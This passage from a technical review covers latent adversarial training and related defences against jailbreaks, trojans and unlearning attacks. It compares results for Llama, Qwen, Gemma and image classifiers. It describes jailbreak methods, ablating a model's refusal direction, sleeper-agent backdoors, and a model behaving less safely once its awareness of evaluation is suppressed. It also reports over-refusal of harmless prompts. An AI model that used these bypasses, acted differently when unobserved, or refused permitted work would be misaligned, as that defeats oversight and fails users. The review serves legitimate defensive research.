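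Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model can stop refusing for many reasons. Mishra and colleagues used activation steering to suppress refusals in six ordinary chat models and recorded success rates of 98% to 100%, but they scored the answers by matching strings of text. If the scoring looks only for stock refusal phrases, a broken model that produces gibberish counts as compliant. Even without an attack, the smallest Qwen model was scored as complying with 55.9% of harmful requests. The problem would be worse for defences such as representation rerouting, whose jailbreak version is meant to make a model answer harmful requests with random-looking text. Che and colleagues used an automatic grader built to judge compliance, which is a better choice.

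Even a fluent harmful answer may be misleading, because steering a model towards a trait with no obvious connection to harm can produce one. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Without steering, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding simple jailbreak prompts to the same steering raised it to 80%.

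That result makes it harder to use internal search to find out how a model behaves when it isn't aware of being tested. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, and one steering vector produced misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. No prompt can reliably remove this awareness, so only an internal intervention can directly test how the model behaves without it. But if steering towards an unrelated trait can make a model less safe, the 8% could come from the reduced awareness or from the steering itself.

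The simplest control for separating these explanations is a random perturbation of the same size, at the same layer and token positions. If random vectors break refusals about as often as the chosen one, the size of the perturbation explains the effect. But almost any optimised attack will beat this control, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction barely moves a linear score. Beating it shows that the direction matters, but not that it represents suspicion or whatever other trait the experimenter named it after. Vectors for unrelated traits, scaled to the same length, are a harder and more informative comparison.

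An experimenter should also run ordinary tests with the perturbation switched on. A model that gives harmful answers but still does arithmetic and writes clearly has probably changed its behaviour in a specific way, while one that has become worse at everything is probably damaged. As a further control, the experimenter can run the same search on a model known to lack the suspected flaw, such as a copy trained without a trojan (a hidden behaviour planted in training). If the search produces the trojan's behaviour in the clean copy too, the search is creating that behaviour.

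None of these controls shows that an input could cause the failure. Showing that requires finding such an input, or at least showing that realistic inputs produce activations close to the perturbed ones. Almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations, and a model can resist a prompt attack yet still fail under steering. The check is straightforward for a planted trojan, because the experimenter knows the trigger and can compare the activations it produces with those the search found.

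Che and colleagues justify tests harsher than real use by analogy with buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load. A bridge that passes such a test will hold its normal load, but one that fails may still be safe to cross. Almost every model tested so far has failed, and even the best unlearned models gained at least 8 points under some attack. Reporting only that a model failed therefore tells an evaluator little. It is more useful to report how large a perturbation was needed to make each model fail, which layer was perturbed, and the scale of that layer's activations.

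For a model with public weights, which inputs are reachable matters much less, because anyone can attack the internals directly by editing activations or fine-tuning the model. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no such attacks.

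## Does training against representation attacks make models more robust?

If a search over activations can uncover a failure that no tester knows how to trigger, training on what the search finds might remove that failure. Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training and moves the attack inside the network:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

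As in Jermyn's proposal, each LAT update first attacks the activations, here with PGD, and then adjusts θ to lower the loss at f(x) + δ. LAT is usually meant to make a model resist bad inputs, and it has often done so. However, the gains vary widely between attacks, and many of the trained models also refuse harmless requests more often.

The method began in computer vision as a way to resist small pixel changes that takes little compute. According to Casper and colleagues, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet-scale networks in 2018, and Singh and colleagues applied it to smaller ones in 2019. Both found that it could improve robustness to such changes as well as accuracy on clean images. Casper and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also fix failures the developer has never seen.

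### Why clean data can't remove a trojan

A small example shows how it might. Suppose a trojan acts through one activation, s, which is 0 on clean inputs and 1 when the trigger is present. The correct class leads the trojan's class by

m = 2 − ws, with w = 6.

The lead m is 2 on clean inputs and −4 on triggered ones. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to w is s/(1 + eᵐ). Because s is 0 on clean inputs, the slope there is also 0, and training on them does not change w.

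A latent attack with a budget of 0.5 can raise s to 0.5. The lead is then −1, the slope is 0.37, and the next update makes w smaller. A random perturbation of the same length hardly helps, because in a layer of 4,096 activations it moves s by about 0.006 on average and lowers s half the time.

### Planted trojans and unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of three kinds of model, then fine-tuned the models on clean data under one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the input (or, for text, the embeddings), adversarial changes to a hidden layer, or random changes to that layer. They ran each method with several budgets, saved many checkpoints, and compared the methods' Pareto frontiers, meaning the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both clean and robust performance.

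The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its trojans were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature that some photographs already contain. The test attacks were 18 kinds of image corruption and distortion not used in training. Every frontier consisted entirely of LAT checkpoints. Casper and colleagues found that LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than pixel training did, both for the unseen attacks and for the patch trojans. For the natural-feature trojans, the advantage was 1.5%. Clean, correctly labeled photographs can contain those features, so perhaps any fine-tuning would have weakened these trojans.

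Pixel training also did some harm, since most checkpoints from most runs were less robust to the 18 unseen attacks than the network was before training. A developer who tested only with PGD would not have noticed this. The harm isn't inevitable, because earlier work found that training on small-norm pixel attacks could help against the same set, as it did in a few runs here.

The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to detect descriptions of people getting hurt. Here each trojan was a single mislabelled example, repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT did about 1% better than embedding training against both the adversarial examples written by people and the trojans. Its best checkpoints balanced clean and robust performance.

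Results were most mixed for Llama-2-7B-chat. Casper and colleagues ran the same experiment with two datasets, BeaverTails and Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chat responses. Each time, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, along with eight trojans, which were keywords that each triggered a string of nonsense. They then fine-tuned it on desirable text only. LAT was better than embedding training at making the model forget harmful text on BeaverTails, and the two methods were about equal on Anthropic's data. LAT was better at removing the trojans on Anthropic's data but worse on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same in both.

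After some fine-tuning runs, the model produced the trojan's nonsense string more readily than before. This happened with random perturbations as well as with embedding and latent attacks, so the effect doesn't require an adversarial search. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training strengthened the backdoor in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when its prompt indicated a particular year.

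The comparison is probably somewhat biased toward LAT. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one with the best clean and robust performance, while input training has no layer to choose. They also pooled LAT runs that used two different distance measures, and adding runs can improve a frontier but can't worsen it. They describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than input training, and they found no principled way to choose the budget.

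### Steering the attack towards a particular failure

Casper and colleagues' attacks were untargeted. If the correct response to a request is a refusal, an untargeted attack succeeds when the model produces anything else, including gibberish. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead used attacks designed to elicit a specific harmful answer.

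Their training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal, c, and a harmful answer, r. Write P_δ for the model's probabilities when its activations carry the perturbation δ. The attack adjusts δ to minimise

−log P_δ(r) − log(1 − P_δ(c)),

and the training step adjusts the model to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

−log P_δ(c) − log(1 − P_δ(r)).

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05 before the attack, and 0.2 and 0.7 after it. The attack's loss has fallen from 5.30 to 0.58, while the training loss has risen from 0.16 to 2.81. (Real answers are many tokens long, so their probabilities are far smaller.)

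A model could achieve a low training loss by refusing everything. To discourage this, Sheshadri and colleagues add a loss on ordinary conversations, computed without perturbations. This loss either rewards the reference answers or penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions.

The attack perturbs the residual stream at four layers at once. For jailbreaks, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own l2 budget. The attack perturbs only the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the training step use different answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one.

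### Jailbreaks

The main experiments added LAT to two other methods. One was refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on the same pairs without any attack, and the other was adversarial training on embeddings. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three runs of each training method:

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT added |
|---|---|---|---|
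| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Attack success: plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Training compute | none | 1× | 9× |

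Refusal training alone accounts for most of the fall in prefilling success. The remaining drop, from 13.5% to 6.8%, is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But it reflects embedding training and LAT combined, and the Llama-3 comparison includes no model with only one of them, so their effects can't be separated. On Llama-2-7B, refusal training and embedding training without LAT cut prefilling success from 27.7% to 4.3%, leaving little for LAT to reduce.

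LAT's advantage in compute is clearer. R2D2, the strongest earlier method, runs GCG during training to find adversarial text. It used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training alone, and about 730 times as much as refusal training with LAT. On Llama-2-7B, refusal training with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on eight of the nine measures.

Untargeted LAT hurt general performance less than targeted LAT did. It defended about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG, so using a harmful target seems to improve robustness.

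The absolute success rates depend heavily on which grader is used. With a different automatic grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, and PAIR's was 54.0% instead of 8.9%. The ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke their own trained model by hand, by presenting a request for weapon instructions as a question for a history class.

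### Trojans with a known effect

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to remove trojans from five language models that other researchers had built for a trojan-hunting competition. A secret keyword made each model answer harmful requests helpfully. Sheshadri's team didn't use the keyword in training, but they knew roughly what it caused, and they trained the models on a separate collection of harmful answers.

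They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) with and without LAT. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate reward model scored the safety of the answers. For one trojan, the average score on prompts containing the keyword was −10.1 originally, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after DPO with LAT. In the least successful case, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0.

Sheshadri and colleagues go further than these numbers support when they suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. After LAT, the same two models scored about 4.0 and 3.9 on prompts without the keyword, so the keyword still made their answers worse. The experiment also trained the models to avoid harmful answers under any perturbation, which targeted the exact behavior the keyword triggered. A developer who doesn't know whether a trojan produces harmful advice, faulty code or something else couldn't target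 the training this way.

LAT reduced general knowledge only slightly. In nine of ten comparisons with DPO alone, it lowered the MMLU score by a point or less, and in the tenth by 2.3 points.

### Unlearning

LAT also made unlearned knowledge harder to recover, though still possible. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books using a rewritten text without their distinctive details. With LAT, jailbreak prompts recovered about half as much knowledge as without it, and plot summaries placed in the prompt recovered about a third as much. MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

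Another experiment tested unlearning of hazardous biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the text the model should forget, reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT reduced the score to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained each model on two passages from the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across all tests of hazardous knowledge, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. For RMU, which disrupts activations on the forgotten subject, the biology scores after retraining were 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could be noise.

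Adding LAT to RMU did not help against Che and colleagues' broader set of tampering attacks. The attacks restored a higher biology score in the model trained with both methods than in the model trained with RMU alone.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

One can also train against attacks on the token embeddings alone. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues capped the change to each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length and took ten attack steps. Their method, CAT, has nearly the same structure as targeted LAT: it raises the log-probability of a refusal, lowers that of the harmful answer, and trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, they added cut-offs to stop the training from lowering it indefinitely.

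A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. Let P₀ be the original model's probabilities on the unperturbed prompt, and let

h = log(P_δ(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P_δ(r)/P₀(r)).

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². If β is 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are about 7.4 times what they were before training. Raising h further increases the loss again, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

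With both methods, training against embedding attacks also made models more robust to attacks in real text, though CAT's gains were uneven. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%. On Phi-3-mini, CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 40%, while CAPO reduced the success rates of PAIR, GCG and a third attack to zero. Each zero is based on 40 harmful requests, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. In total, training used at least 299 times less compute than R2D2.

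In a control run, fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack didn't make it more robust, which suggests that the perturbations matter. A single attack step worked about as well as ten, with slightly worse trade-offs. Xhonneux and colleagues didn't report the sudden collapses that are common in single-step training of image classifiers.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggested testing with embedding attacks as a substitute for GCG that takes less compute. The reported p-value, 0.0075, implies a sample of only four models, all variants of Gemma. That is too few to show that the substitute works across model families.

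Training sets of harmful requests contain many blunt commands, so a model can learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused blunt requests for bomb-making instructions and answered polite ones. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while a CAT model built from a closely related base answered 97.5%. Standard knowledge tests missed this problem because they usually leave out the chat formatting that surrounds a real user's message.

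### A theory of why perturbed embeddings help with text

CAT trains on vectors that no text produces, so its success against text attacks needs explaining. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result for a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearity. The model's prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved example, whose answer it has to predict. An attacker may change the inputs of the last M solved examples, each by at most ρ.

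They train this model on perturbed embeddings with budget ε, using an upper bound on the adversarial loss that they can solve exactly. The trained model's error under attack on the inputs is then at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against larger embedding perturbations tightens the guarantee against changed inputs.

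The size of the effect depends on how ε compares with σ_min. If σ_min is 1 and ε is 0.05, ε⁴ is about 0.000006 and the bound barely changes. With the embedding matrix held fixed, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. With a very large ε, the model therefore ignores the solved examples, so an attacker can't mislead it by changing them, but it can't learn from them either. The constant in the bound allows for that outcome.

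The singular values suggested an improvement. If some are very large, the numerator grows, and if some are very small, the denominator shrinks. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their variance and call the result ER-CAT. They compared the quality of the models' answers with those of a fixed reference model, so a higher win rate means a more useful model:

| Model | Original win rate | CAT | ER-CAT | GCG success: original, CAT, ER-CAT |
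|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0%, 23.6%, 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 41.8%, 18.0%, 16.0% |

CAT lowered GCG's success on all six models but also made them less useful, Mistral drastically so. ER-CAT recovered much of the loss on Vicuna and some of it on Mistral, but did worse than CAT on the other four. The new penalty may not have caused these gains, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Changing the penalty's strength made surprisingly little difference, which is another reason for doubt.

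### What LAT does to refusal inside the model

In many chat models, one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses. To find it, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, an attacker with access to the activations can replace each activation x with

x − r̂(r̂ · x),

which removes everything along r̂ and often stops the refusals.

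Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated refusal more heavily in two directions in Llama-2-7B-chat, rather than spreading it over more directions, which might have protected against this. They took the differences in activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and measured how much of the variation each main direction explained. The top two directions explained about 74% after untargeted LAT, 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The second direction differed most, explaining 20% after LAT and about 5% in the other two models.

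Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent it 520 harmful requests. The original model still refused 20.4% of them, the LAT model 16.9% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The researchers conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to this attack. But the gap between the original and LAT models could be sampling noise, so it is safer to conclude that LAT gave no protection and embedding training gave some.

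The LAT model resisted refusal directions taken from the original model better than it resisted its own. Its own direction also did the most damage to the other two models. An attacker with access to any of these models could therefore use LAT to find a better refusal direction. These results come from one model and one kind of edit.

### Refusing harmless requests

OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a process on a computer. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, tested Llama-3-8B on 130 of them. The original model refused 10.0%, compared with 37.2% after latent adversarial training (LAT) and 44.6% after targeted LAT.

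*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same increase in refusals for its own version of targeted LAT, from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama-3-8B. The increase was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.6% to 21.5%, and smallest on Mistral-7B, from 1.2% to 4.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but GPT-4 wrote those requests to match the style of the harmful ones, whereas OR-Bench's prompts are chosen because models tend to refuse them.

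Yi and colleagues found a likely cause in the activations. Before adversarial training on refusal, the activations for borderline prompts were among those for harmless prompts. Afterwards, they had moved part of the way towards those for harmful prompts.

Their remedy, LATPC, has two parts. During training, it replaces PGD with a fixed formula. It subtracts a multiple of the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, using only the coordinates where that difference varies least from one pair of requests to another. After training, a linear classifier at each layer checks whether a prompt looks borderline. If its score Wh + b is too high, the method moves the activation h along W/‖W‖ by

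(t − Wh − b)/‖W‖,

where t is the highest score allowed. This is the shortest l2 change that brings the score down to t. In effect it is a representation attack on the classifier, which the defender uses to prevent a needless refusal.

The 2026 journal version reports that LATPC cut the refusal rate to 26.2%, compared with 29.2% for ReFAT, an earlier method that trains against removal of the refusal direction. The difference is four prompts out of 130. The preprint's ablation gives 36.2% for the same model, which would make it worse than ReFAT. The correction clearly reduces refusals, since switching it off in that ablation raised the rate to 52.3%. Even with the correction, LATPC's models refused two to three times as many borderline prompts as the original Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

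### Losses that a knowledge test misses

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used targeted LAT as a baseline for their own defence. They tested it on four models against twelve jailbreaks. Safety here is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers:

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
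| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

LAT lowered Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score by less than two points, but the model lost most of its ability to follow instructions, so a small drop in MMLU is weak evidence that a model is still useful after LAT. Llama's near-perfect safety score is also less impressive given the low fluency score a judge gave its answers to harmful requests. Unreadable answers count as safe because they can't help an attacker.

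These results may reflect the settings as much as the method. Assogba and colleagues describe a single configuration, with an l2 budget of 6.0 and 16 attack steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, also perturbs four layers but with a budget of 2.0 and 8 steps. The effect of a budget depends on the scale of the model's activations, so one that suits Qwen may badly damage Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the budget for each experiment and reported much smaller losses.

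### Stronger and less familiar attacks

The most reliable gain is robustness to GCG. In Chen and colleagues' tests, targeted LAT cut the average harmfulness of answers under GCG, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 29.8 to 4.5 on Llama-3-8B, from 49.9 to 6.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3 to 9.7 on Mistral-7B. It also cut the harmfulness of answers to requests in other languages by roughly half or more. Untargeted LAT is less reliable. Yi and colleagues found that it cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 20.8% to 2.5% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, but only from 28% to 26% on those in AdvBench.

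Results were worse against an attack that combines a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix:

| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8% | 76% |
| LAT | 85.5% | 77% |
| Targeted LAT | 12.9% | 67% |
| LATPC | 13.8% | 63% |

Targeted LAT nearly defeated this attack on HarmBench, but the attack still succeeded two thirds of the time on AdvBench, so testing on HarmBench alone would be misleading. LATPC did well on HarmBench only because of the correction applied after training, without which the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time. This is odd because the correction is meant to reduce refusals, and Yi and colleagues don't explain it.

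Targeted LAT also does little against CodeChameleon, which disguises a harmful request as an encrypted programming task. It lowered the attack's harmfulness score only from 22.3 to 19.2 on Llama-3-8B, and by about three points on the other two models. Chen and colleagues think the training is too narrow, because it always pushes the model towards the same kind of harmful answer, while real jailbreaks produce code, role-play and much else.

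Another method trains the model against a large set of perturbations at an early layer that must have different effects deeper in the network. Each column of a matrix C holds the average effect of one perturbation, and the attack maximises C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If two perturbations each shift the deeper layer by length 1, the nuclear norm is √2 (about 1.41) when the shifts are in the same direction and 2 when they are at right angles. The attack therefore favours effects that are both large and different, and it requires no examples of harmful answers.

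This method reduced CodeChameleon's score to 8.3 on Llama-3-8B, 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9 on Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B refused 19.5% of borderline prompts, about half the rate under targeted LAT, so robustness doesn't require a large rise in refusals. The training data included other prompts from OR-Bench, though, which probably helped. In a separate experiment, training on the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat training on one targeted direction. This supports training on varied perturbations, but Sheshadri and colleagues' attack finds a new perturbation for every request, so it is already more varied than a single direction.

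None of these gains holds reliably against an attacker who can edit the model. When Mishra and colleagues steered a LAT-trained Llama-3, it still complied with most harmful requests. LAT trains against perturbations up to a fixed size, and an attacker with the weights can use larger ones.

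## How robust have image classifiers become, and at what cost?

Tests of language-model defences differ in their attacks, graders and sets of harmful requests, which makes progress hard to measure. Image classification has one test that almost everyone runs, which is AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 test images with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores about 44% on it, slightly less than the 45.8% it kept under their own PGD attack. The best score below is 75%. These are some of the steps in between:

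| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD examples | 87% | 44% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
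| 2025 | A vision transformer, trained for longer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The scores from 2019 to 2024 come from the RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. The last score comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), whose network isn't on the leaderboard. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on the leaderboard.

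Under the l2 norm, with a budget of 0.5, Wu and colleagues reached 86.1% and the leaderboard's best network reached 85.0%. RobustBench has no l2 table for ImageNet. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, its best ImageNet score is 59.7%, from a large transformer with 78.6% clean accuracy, and the runner-up is 0.1 points behind. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for that runner-up on a sample of 1,000 images, where the standard error is about 1.5 points, so small differences at the top mean little.

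The literature also contains a higher CIFAR-10 score, 75.28%, but it is out of date. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step, added after training, that suppresses small variations in a network's activations around their average. Bunzel lists a network with this step as the most robust of all, but RobustBench now gives it 73.10%, slightly less than the 73.71% of the same architecture without the step. The MeanSparse entries for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the l2 norm also score below their unmodified counterparts. RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, so a later attack presumably removed the gain. Under an adaptive attack in the MeanSparse paper, the step had still improved a smaller network's accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points.

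### The TRADES loss

PGD training rewards a network for giving the attacked image the right label. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits this into two goals, being right on the clean image and giving the same answer after the attack. The loss for one image is

CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the network's probabilities most, whether or not its original prediction was correct.

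Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the total loss is 1.24, and most of it comes from the difference between the two predictions.

A larger β should increase robustness and lower clean accuracy, but robustness improves only up to a point. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% by β = 6. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets.

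Training this way takes about nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes' worth of work with ten attack steps, compared with three for an ordinary update. (The rule of K + 1 would predict a factor of 11, but an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not for the weights, which makes it cheaper than a training update.)

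### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks can usually train long past the point where they fit the training images without getting much worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that this isn't true of adversarial training. Partway through, robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting, and their remedy was early stopping.

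In practice, researchers compare checkpoints saved during training and keep the most robust one. For their 70.7% network of 2023, Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and kept the version that did best.

Rice and colleagues' network scores 53.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network, though Rice and colleagues' network is twice as wide. Some of the nine-point gain credited to TRADES may therefore have come from stopping training at a good moment. More data reduces the need to stop early. Wu and colleagues had 50 million synthetic images and used the last checkpoint.

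### More images and larger networks

The biggest gains came from training data. RobustBench has four entries with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained on different images:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With extra photographs (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
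| With 50 million better synthetic images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. These models are trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so they add variety but no new photographs. That variety is apparently enough, since one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks scored 71.7% after training only on synthetic images.

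Other details changed between those four entries, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. Wu and colleagues varied only the share of synthetic images. With none, their transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.2% on clean images. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the figures were 73.8% and 94.4%. Since they didn't stop training early, robust overfitting probably explains part of the 17-point gap.

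Increasing model size helps less. With the same 100 million synthetic images, going from 36 million to 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 66.1%. The large transformer behind the 75% score made a similar gain from longer training, rising from 72.2% after 2,000 epochs to 75% after 10,000.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. Bunzel's comparison from July 2026 fills in the missing number. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between robust networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture:

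| Dataset and budget | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Every l2-robust network that Bunzel compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture scores lower, by at least 0.84 points. A few other l2-robust networks seem to lose nothing, but they were compared with different architectures. The best of them, a WideResNet-70-16, scores 0.40 points above the 95.34% of an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which Bunzel used because he had no ordinary score for the WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, one robust network does beat an ordinary network of the same architecture, by 0.39 points. However, Bunzel's ordinary ImageNet scores come mostly from older training recipes, which gives robust networks with modern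 recipes an advantage.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made a fairer comparison by training three sizes of one transformer on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. On RobustBench, the robust versions have clean accuracies of 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%, roughly 8 to 9 points lower.

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk. The 2025 transformer reaches 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.8% for RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for the best single WideResNet-70-16.

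### Robustness outside the trained norm

All these scores apply to one norm and one budget. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a network trained against l-infinity attacks can still fail almost completely against small shifts of the pixels. To defend against several attacks at once, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on them together in 2019, either by averaging the attacks' losses or by using whichever attack raised the loss most on each image. With both methods, the networks were less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

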